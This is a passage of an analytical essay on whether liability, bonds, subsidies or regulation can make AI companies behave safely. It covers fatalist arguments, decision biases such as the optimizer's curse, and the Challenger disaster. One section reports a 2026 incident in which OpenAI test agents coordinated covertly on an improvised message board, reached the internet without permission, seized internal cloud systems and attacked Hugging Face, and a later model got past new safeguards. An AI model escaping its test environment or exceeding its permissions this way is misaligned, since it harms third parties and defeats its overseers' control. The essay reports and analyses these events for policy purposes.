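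Weil and Trout disagree about whether to cap AI developers' liability. American law has capped the liability of nuclear operators since 1957 and requires them to insure up to the cap. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which the developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. The limit would make the risk insurable, and bankruptcy limits what a company can pay in any case. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks it makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes. Since nobody can yet write rules that would make AI safe, as regulators can for reactors, he wants developers and their insurers to remain exposed to the worst losses.

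### A bond posted before the launch

Another way to deal with a company that could not pay afterwards is to take the money first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a bond of this kind in a mathematical model of a race. Two rivals are close to deploying an AI system that can do all human cognitive work, and whoever deploys first wins most or all of the prize. The model uses these quantities, with two of Tan's symbols changed to avoid confusion with earlier ones:

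- *V* is the value of the prize if the system is safe.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe.
- *f* is the fraction of the prize that the slower rival still gets.
- *D* is the loss that each rival suffers if the system is unsafe, whichever of them deployed it.

The rival that deploys first expects (1 − *f*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*. The other expects *f* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*. The catastrophe costs both of them the same, so it cancels out when a company compares going first with going second. The company deploys as soon as

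*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*f*) × *π*).

*D* does not appear in this condition, so a worse catastrophe does not make anyone wait longer. Now suppose a regulator makes the company deposit a bond *K* that it loses if its system proves unsafe. Only the company that deploys can lose the bond, so this cost does not cancel, and the condition becomes

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *K*) / ((1 − 2*f*) × *π*).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that *I* is $20 billion, *π* is 80%, *D* is $500 billion, and the winner takes everything, so *f* is 0.

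| Situation | Prize needed before the company deploys |
|---|---|
| No bond | $25bn |
| Bond of $50bn | $37.5bn |
| Bond of $50bn, and the slower rival gets a quarter of the prize | $75bn |
| The company counts its own expected loss from a catastrophe | $150bn |
| A planner counts both rivals' expected losses | $275bn |

Without a bond, the company will deploy for any prize between $25 billion and $150 billion, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A $50 billion bond removes only a small part of it. Reaching the planner's threshold would require a bond of twice *D*, or $1 trillion here, which Tan concedes no one could post. He therefore recommends a bond as large as companies can afford, combined with an agreement to share the prize.

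The race is worse when a company thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 75%, going first seems to save it an expected $25 billion in catastrophic losses. That is more than the $20 billion cost of deploying, so without a bond the company would deploy even if there were no prize. Tan cites Anthropic's reasons for staying at the frontier as an example of this thinking.

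These results depend heavily on the assumption that if one company waits, the other will deploy. *D* cancels only because waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If the rival might wait too, as Askell and colleagues hope, the size of the danger matters again. Tan also has mainly the United States and China in mind, and no regulator could make either of them post a bond. Requiring a bond is more practical for companies under a single government.

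### Rewards where compulsion is blocked

All of these measures need legislators or judges willing to impose costs on AI companies. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, saw little willingness to do that in Washington in April 2026, when the federal government was trying to remove restrictions to compete with China. He proposes rewarding safety instead. Developers would get tax credits for safety research, and their customers might get 10% off the cost of using a certified model. Companies with a good safety record would get priority for government contracts.

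Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of new treatments followed. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credits changed what they spent it on. He sees the same opportunity at AI companies, and notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%. Ball would instead offer some protection from lawsuits to developers that volunteer for certification by private bodies, though this would remove part of the pressure that Weil wants to increase.

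A company might claim the credit for capabilities research, since many safety benchmarks also improve as models become more capable. Arbel wants audits to prevent this, and doubts that companies would go to much trouble to misuse modest subsidies when they already spend so much on capabilities. But subsidies that modest are also unlikely to stop a profitable launch. In the first section's invented example, the company would need a reward of about $0.99 billion to wait. Society would gain $3 billion from the delay, so the payment might be worth making once, but it would encourage other companies to threaten dangerous launches. Rewards are better suited to funding research that a company has no strong reason to avoid.

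### What a price cannot correct

The weak point in the case for making companies pay is that damages and bonds deter a company only if it thinks it might have to pay. In the first section's example, the company launched despite full liability because it believed the risk was a tenth of its true size.

Tan's bond has the same problem. If the company in the race believes its system is 99% likely to be safe, rather than 80%, it expects to lose only $0.5 billion of its $50 billion deposit. The bond raises the prize the company would need to deploy from $20.2 billion to $20.7 billion, which is hardly a deterrent. Tan also describes a stricter version that the formula does not capture, in which the company forfeits the bond whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. Because the expected loss from the bond no longer depends on the company's opinion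 of its own system, even the overconfident company would need a prize of about $71 billion to deploy without a certificate.

Shavell considered this problem in an extension of his 1983 model, in which the regulator knows something about the general level of danger that the companies do not. Companies that underestimate the danger take too little care even when they have to pay for all the harm. A safety standard can correct this error, but only if the regulator is better informed than the companies.

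Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address the same problem, since a premium is a certain cost that the company must pay now, whatever it believes about the risk. The premium can deter a launch even if the insurer underestimates the risk. In the first section's example, an insurer that put the 1% risk at only 0.3% would still charge at least $1.5 billion for full cover, so the company would call off a launch worth $1 billion. But an insurer that relied on the company's own tests could easily repeat the company's mistake.

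## The fatalist views that no pressure on companies will matter

Fatalists about AI companies believe that neither persuasion nor law will change the outcome that matters, which for most of them is whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They usually rely on at least one of three claims:

- Selection: investors and suppliers of computing power leave only profit-maximisers at the frontier.
- Replacement: if one company holds back, another will deploy much the same thing.
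- Insufficiency: pressure changes what companies do, but by far less than the danger requires.

People often treat these views as one, although they have different consequences. For instance, a law that bound every developer in the world would address both selection and replacement, but it could still be insufficient if it were weak.

### Selection by investors

Hermle argued in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024) that selection forces any developer that wants to stay at the frontier to act like a profit-maximiser, whatever its founders believe. Only large technology companies and a few big investors can pay for the computing power a frontier model needs, and they have to justify the expense. If Microsoft thought OpenAI might shelve a model worth billions for altruistic reasons, it would do better to fund a less scrupulous company or build the model itself. Hermle's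 main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Within hours, Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing power, and Altman soon returned.

This can happen without anyone being cynical. A company can employ many people who sincerely care about safety and let them do their work as long as it requires little sacrifice from the company. When safety conflicts with a very profitable launch, employees who object may leave, and the rest may find reasons to think the launch was responsible.

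But competition for investors still leaves room for other motives. OpenAI capped its investors' profits for years, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, yet both raised billions. Both also held back valuable models in 2026 and remained at the frontier. Investors evidently tolerate some caution, but those delays lasted only weeks or months and ended in a launch. Nobody knows whether investors would tolerate a company that abandoned its best model.

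Selection also leaves room for concessions that put a company at little disadvantage. A company that gives 5% of its computing power to safety research loses less than one that does all its work 5% more slowly, so outsiders may achieve more by asking for resources than for delay. But OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised suggests that this approach has limits too.

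Hermle does not conclude that all pressure is useless. If selection is real, voluntary promises are unreliable, but a law that applies to every frontier developer leaves investors without a less careful rival to fund. Hermle therefore wants people to focus less on companies' internal rules and more on legislation. Companies will lobby against such laws, but selection leads to fatalism only if companies can always block the laws or make them meaningless.

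### Replacement by rivals

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. In their view, a developer can either hasten full automation or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

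The fatalists' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Even civilisations that had no contact with each other developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigated farms, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

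This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely prevents a technology from existing. It is much weaker evidence about deployment, where companies often choose between launching now and launching after more safety work. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. If a rival would launch a similar model six months later, a company that waits may still give the world six more months to prepare.

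Barnett and colleagues are also optimistic about the future they consider inevitable, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares their position to belief in predestination and replies that people have steered technology before.

### Why knowing the danger may not stop a launch

Rivals might deploy a system even if everyone knew it was dangerous. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains why. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall on other people, so someone who cares about humanity can still have good personal reasons to take the risk.

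In one of Grace's examples, a person can use an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that AI lawyers have bad motives and that giving them business gradually takes power away from humanity. But one customer adds only a tiny share of the harm, and the person isn't willing to pay thousands of dollars more to avoid it.

In her other example, someone must choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call the project off. This person expects some future model to threaten humanity's existence, but puts the chance that it is this one at only 1%. Calling off the project would badly damage the person's career, and the person values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as that career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, so they deploy the model. For the risk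 to outweigh the loss of a whole career, they would have to value humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as the career.

Neither person misjudges the danger. In the first section's decision rule, their *q* is accurate but their *s* is small.

Belief in replacement makes matters worse. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *r* that somebody else will cause the same harm if it holds back. Its restraint then prevents the harm only in the remaining cases, and if it is moved by conscience rather than by fear of a lawsuit, it launches when

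*b* > (1 − *r*) × *q* × *s* × *H*.

Imagine two identical companies that would each gain $1 billion from a launch. Each cares enough about other people to count the expected harm as $3 billion, so either would wait if it were alone. But each is 80% sure that the other will launch anyway. Waiting then seems to have only a 20% chance of preventing the harm, which makes it worth $0.6 billion, so both launch, and each can take the other's launch as proof that it was right. If they had put the probability at 50% and nothing else had changed, waiting would have been worth $1.5 billion, and both would have waited.

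*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game with the same feature, in which building AI has a 50% chance of destroying everything and each player does best by copying the other. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that makes the general point. They wrote that influential people's belief that technology drives history has consequences, whether or not the belief is true.

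A company is normally liable for harm it causes, even if a rival would have caused the same harm a month later. So when executives firmly believe that a rival would do the same thing anyway, appeals to conscience will achieve little, but the prospect of damages can still influence them.

### Insufficiency, and campaigners who still trust in law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the starkest version of the view that pressure on companies is not enough. He wants an international treaty to shut down advanced AI development. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he told the *New York Times* that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

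Yudkowsky gave his reasons in 2022, in passages that Grace quotes. He argued that hardware and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to too. If all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up. Restraint would delay the danger but wouldn't remove it unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

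Ordinary regulation might fall short for another reason. The danger from most technologies grows with the amount in use, so someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, in which case even rules as effective as those for nuclear power would be inadequate.

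How inadequate lesser measures are depends on how dangerous each system is. Suppose ten companies plan to deploy powerful systems and a regulator stops nine of them. If each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls from 40% to 5%. If each has a 90% chance, the total risk falls only from nearly 100% to 90%. Yudkowsky's dismissal of lesser measures makes sense if the risk from each system is that high. Grace suspects that many pessimists treat any regulation that would miss some dangerous projects as worthless, without considering the numbers.

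Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect disaster under present policies, but they campaign for a ban because they think law could prevent it. Yudkowsky can sound like a complete fatalist, as when he announced on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Both he and Soares belong with those who want to compel companies, although they ask for far more than liability or insurance.

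Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, that no government would race to build a machine it expected to kill its own people. North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them. If a few leaders still failed to understand the danger, the major powers could monitor them and threaten force. They point out that the world has avoided a large-scale nuclear war for eighty years, and think eighty years without superhuman AI might be enough.

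Yudkowsky and Soares's optimism about governments is compatible with Grace's pessimism about individuals, because they assume different levels of risk. Someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster may take the gamble, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might accept 5% in return for great wealth and power. But if death is nearly certain, nobody has anything to gain. Their treaty therefore depends on convincing leaders that the danger is extreme, and they admit they don't know whether leaders will believe it.

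### The idle argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines fatalism as the view that the future is inevitable and people are powerless to shape it. Ancient philosophers knew an argument for doing nothing on these grounds, called the idle or lazy argument. If a sick man's fate is to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. If his fate is not to recover, a doctor won't help. One or the other must be his fate, so he has no reason to call a doctor.

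The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that fate can include the actions that lead to an outcome. Lexitechnia's *The Lazy Argument* reproduces the passage of Cicero's *On Fate* that reports this reply. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to say that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If the wrestler Milo is going to compete at Olympia, he is also going to have an opponent. Similarly, the sick man's recovery may be certain only because he is certain to call a doctor.

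It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by reasoning that pressure on companies is futile if AI will cause a catastrophe and unnecessary if it won't. One of the two will happen, but it doesn't follow that it would happen whatever people did. The outcome may depend on whether legislators pass a law, and that may depend on whether anyone campaigns for it.

Optimists can make this mistake too. Someone confident that governments will stop dangerous launches might decide there is no need to press them to do so. If everyone reasoned this way, dangerous launches could go ahead.

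Hermle and Barnett and colleagues explain how investors or rivals would cancel out one company's restraint, rather than relying on the idle argument. Their explanations could be right, but they are predictions about what would happen if a company behaved differently, so they need evidence and can be more or less probable.

### What pressure is worth if it will probably fail

Suppose there is an 80% chance that fatalism is true and pressure on companies makes no difference. In the other 20% of cases, pressure cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The expected reduction is

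20% × (20% − 15%) = 1 percentage point.

The table shows how this changes with the strength of the case for fatalism. The last column assumes the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, as in the first section's example.

| Probability that fatalism is true | Expected reduction in risk | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | $12.5bn |
| 80% | 1 point | $5bn |
| 95% | 0.25 points | $1.25bn |
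| 99% | 0.05 points | $0.25bn |

A $100 million campaign would be worth the money unless fatalism were more than 99.6% likely to be true. The case for trying would be stronger still if the catastrophe killed everyone. So someone who thinks fatalism is merely probable should usually still support pressure.

A fatalist's best answer is that weak measures do harm when they fail. They take up the time of people who could be working on something stronger, and they can make the public feel safe when it isn't. Hermle worries about this with companies' safety frameworks, since policymakers who believe that companies already have the problem under control will feel less need to legislate.

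This effect would not have to be large to cancel the whole benefit. Suppose weak measures fail in 80% of cases, and the false reassurance then raises the risk by 1.25 percentage points. The expected harm is one percentage point, which equals the benefit.

But a strict fatalist can't appeal to false reassurance. It raises the risk only if people would otherwise have done something to lower it, and in that case some kind of pressure does matter. The appeal is an argument for stronger measures, like Yudkowsky's argument for a treaty.

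Weak measures can also prepare the way for stronger ones. Grace thinks that even a delay of a year or two could be very valuable. In that time, safety research continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 as covid spread. If the public changes its mind during a one-year delay, that could lead to several more years of delay.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the measure. A company's own promise is especially likely to reassure people falsely, because the company benefits from their trust. A law requiring companies to report accidents should carry less of this risk, since each report of a serious accident gives the public a reason to ask for further action.

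### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists many valuable technologies that people knowingly gave up or slowed down, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. If valuable technologies were inevitable, such cases should be rare. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even technologies that nobody opposed sometimes advanced slowly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think.

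The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas made a similar case in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though many need further study. He thinks people overlook them because the weapons states built are much better known than the ones they dropped. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

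The fatalists are sometimes right. Maas acknowledges that cost, technical doubts or bureaucratic quarrels explain many of his cases, and that only a few seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. Only those few count as evidence that outside pressure works.

Nuclear power is the clearest example of such pressure. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power entirely. These decisions sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths, since the alternatives were often dirtier. They also held back the technology. Plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 construction slowed, and engineers had fewer chances to learn.

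Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison for AI, because nothing could replace them and many countries built them despite international opposition. Maas's figures weaken that comparison, since most states that considered building nuclear weapons dropped the idea. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a genuine exception, but note that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, whereas AI provides one quickly.

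Regulators would also find AI harder to police than nuclear power. Anyone can see that a company is building a reactor, but a data centre used to train an AI model may look just like one used to update a search engine.

Human challenge trials during the covid pandemic are a closer parallel to a decision about deployment. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can be much faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts reports that such trials might have made covid vaccines available over a month earlier. Thousands of people may have died because of the delay, and the economic losses may have been between billions and trillions of dollars. But the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials. Medical ethics discouraged challenge trials, and review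 boards enforced that norm. A company that ignored the boards might have lost its standing in the medical world and even gone out of business.

Vaccine makers had less to gain from breaking the rules than an AI company might. Most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, and demand would not have disappeared within a month or two. AI companies can expect to keep more of the gains from an early launch. Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to build and made no money along the way, or when one institution controlled it. Companies can already profit from selling AI at intermediate stages, and many organisations develop it.

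Medicine also had regulators who could refuse approval. AI Impacts notes that these officials are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they tend to be cautious. Few AI launches need approval from anyone outside the company. If AI developers had to finish certain safety tests before launch, they would need much the same patience that vaccine makers showed, but someone would also need the power to block a launch.

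## Whether companies misjudge the risk or knowingly accept it

The right lever depends on whether a bad launch happened because the company misjudged the danger or because it understood the danger and launched anyway. Information and outside checks help in the first case, while penalties and rules help in the second.

Outsiders rarely learn what executives believed, but they can still predict some of the executives' mistakes. Researchers have identified situations where even careful, well-meaning people tend to be too optimistic.

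### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A company deciding how to launch a model will usually compare several plans and pick the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen plan will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because all estimates contain some error, and a plan is more likely to rank highest if its estimate overstates its value.

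The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for options that are actually equally good. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical size of an error), and with 30 options by about two. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their figures that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

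The options that people understand least cause the most trouble. A reader of the post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is reliable and reads 50. The other nine are rough guesses that range from 36 to 60, but each of those boxes contains 45 coins. The box marked 60 looks best, yet it holds fewer coins than the box reliably marked 50.

Smith and Winkler's solution is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. In the simplest case, the estimate keeps a weight of

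*u*² / (*u*² + *e*²),

where *u* measures how much the true values of similar options vary and *e* is the typical error. Suppose that launches have been worth $0.5 billion on average, with a *u* of $1 billion.

| Invented plan | Estimate | Typical error | Weight | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch of a new model | $2bn | $2bn | 0.2 | $0.8bn |
| Limited launch of a well-tested model | $1.2bn | $0.5bn | 0.8 | $1.06bn |

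The correction reverses the choice. But it needs a record of similar cases, and a model with new abilities may not have one.

The curse also affects safety testing. If a company tries 30 versions of a safeguard and keeps the one with the best score, it should expect that safeguard to do worse in use than it did in the test.

### Five companies and one dangerous model

A similar problem arises when several companies can each do something that affects everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) assumes that each actor cares only about the common good and goes ahead if it thinks the result will be beneficial. A harmful project still happens as soon as one actor is optimistic enough. For instance, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 thinking that a few would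 do little harm.

Suppose that five companies have built similar models, all of them dangerous. None would knowingly deploy a dangerous model for profit, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one deploys is 41%. With ten companies it would be 65%.

Real companies probably make correlated errors, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and often use the same public tests. In the table's middle row, a shared blind spot has a 5% chance of misleading every company at once, and separate mistakes raise each company's total chance of error to 10%.

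| Source of the errors | At least one company deploys | All five deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 41% | 0.001% |
| Partly a shared blind spot | 28% | 5% |
| Entirely a shared blind spot | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors make a dangerous launch less likely than independent errors would, but when one happens, the other companies are likely to make the same mistake. They also make agreement less reassuring, because if five companies with the same blind spot all call a model safe, their verdicts provide little more evidence than one company's would.

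The unilateralist's curse applies to companies that take their own estimates at face value. A company that understood the problem would ask what it should believe if every rival had considered deploying a similar model and decided to wait. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and that the threshold rises to one standard deviation with four actors. Competition encourages the opposite reaction, because a company can launch first if its rivals hesitate.

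### Executives who bet on themselves

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' confidence by how long they held their stock options. Chief executives receive much of their pay in shares and options, so their wealth already depends heavily on their own company. A prudent executive would normally cash in options once they are valuable enough and invest the money elsewhere. Some instead hold them until they are about to expire, which suggests that they expect the share price to keep rising under their leadership.

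In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate used this behaviour to identify which chief executives of several hundred large American companies were overconfident between 1980 and 1994. The odds of buying another company were 65% higher for overconfident executives than for the rest. Investors also reacted worse to their deals, with the buyer's shares falling by about 0.9% around the announcement, against about 0.1% for other executives' deals.

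Malmendier and Tate found that holding the options did not pay off on average, which counts against the alternative explanation that these executives knew something good about their companies. The executives had a great deal of their own money at stake and still made deals that the market disliked, so using liability to increase *s*, the share of the harm that a company bears, wouldn't have corrected their beliefs.

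Company takeovers are very different from AI safety, and nobody has published a comparable study of AI executives. But founding a frontier developer probably attracts people who believe they can handle a dangerous technology better than others would.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching, but the company's managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the evidence.

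In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the flight was acceptably safe. When she began her research, she had expected to find, roughly, that they had put a schedule ahead of people's lives.

Engineers had first seen hot gas damage a seal in 1981. They analysed the damage, decided it was within the safety margin, and kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Each decision seemed reasonable given the one before, but together they led the organisation to accept damage that the original design did not allow for.

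The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers at NASA tended to put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. An organisation may therefore not have a single *q* for the first section's decision rule, and its decision depends on whose estimate reaches the person making it.

An AI developer could easily fall into the same pattern. Models often misbehave in tests, usually without doing any damage, so staff may come to see some misbehaviour as routine.

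### The ignored warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of an AI company's judgement failing. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the *New York Times* report on these emails. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

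Around May 26, other staff noticed that an agent (a model working on a task by itself) was using an improvised message board, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and staff traced it to the same message board. But *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the employees on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

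In early July, the agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services. The company investigated, fixed a flaw by July 6 and believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). WIRED found in OpenAI's report that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know about the message board on that date.

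The attack began two days later and peaked between July 11 and July 13, but OpenAI didn't notice. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on July 21. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 700 agents in the attack.

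Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Those warnings were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets, so they don't show that anyone foresaw what the models would do. But some of the employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

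OpenAI conceded in its report on the break-in that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and is improving its practices but needs to move faster. His reply is in 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the *Times* story. When Reuters asked about the older warnings, a spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

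In August, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. But in September it disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

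### Misjudgement, indifference or haste

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) blames a "greedy company" and compares the emails to the Ford Pinto scandal, in which critics accused Ford of selling a car it knew to be dangerous. The executives' reply partly supports this reading. By the employees' account, the executives discussed the release date and did not dispute the risk.

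But much of the other evidence points to a false belief. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe, which it would hardly have done if it had known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It also thought it had fixed the problem on July 6. And the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. Indifference to other people's losses doesn't explain why a company would leave itself so exposed.

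Executives may knowingly accept risks, including risks to their own company, because speed is worth so much to them. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. If this explanation is right, the cause in the decision rule is a very large *b*, the gain from launching, rather than a small *s* or a mistaken *q*.

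Indifference can also cause misjudgement, because a company has little reason to pay for information that wouldn't change its decision. In the first section's example, a company stood to gain $1 billion from a launch that it believed had a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. Suppose the 0.1% is an average of two possibilities: a 90% chance that the launch is perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that the probability of harm is 1%. With a perfect test, the company could find out which is true.

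| Share of the harm the company bears | Expected profit without the test | Expected profit with the test | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.99bn | $0.99bn | Nothing |
| 100% | $0.5bn | $0.9bn | $0.4bn |

With a 2% share, the company would launch whatever the result, so it would not test. It could then say truthfully that it had not known about the danger. With full liability, it would pay up to $400 million for the test. Liability can therefore improve a company's beliefs as well as its incentives, but only if the company realises that it is unsure. A company that was certain the probability was 0.1% would see no point in testing, even with full liability.

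This fits the OpenAI case fairly well. The two employees warned about monitoring, which would have helped the company learn how advanced its models were. Its executives probably didn't foresee the break-in, but they chose to remain less informed than they could have been. Most plausibly, the company misjudged the risk and acted hastily, with the haste partly causing the misjudgement. California has sued the company, which raises the separate question of whether this amounts to legal fault.

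### Hindsight, and mistakes in the other direction

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told that a particular side had won rated that outcome as having been more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the result.

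Journalists also look for warnings after an accident, and in a large company they will usually find some. Suppose executives receive 100 serious warnings a year and one of them comes before a disaster. If acting on each warning cost $2 million and the disaster cost $500 million, the company should act on all of them, even though ignoring 99 of them would be harmless. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such emails its executives received, or how many were false alarms.

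Some of the criticism still holds. The two employees named the specific missing safeguard in advance. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system may reflect lessons from the attack, but WIRED notes that the company had left out long-established ways of isolating a network, which it could have used without foreseeing the attack.

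If companies were making honest, unbiased mistakes, they would sometimes be too cautious. A possible example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. When it released that version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have been unnecessary, though it did little harm, and OpenAI couldn't have known the outcome in advance. It's too early to say whether the same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra.

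Clear examples of excessive caution are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that such caution is rare. If a company wrongly holds back a safe model, a rival will probably launch something similar, and nobody will investigate the first company's decision. A dangerous launch is much more likely to leave evidence, such as victims and documents. Counting known failures will therefore exaggerate how often companies are reckless, even if they do tend toward recklessness, as the research on overconfidence suggests.

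### What would tell the explanations apart

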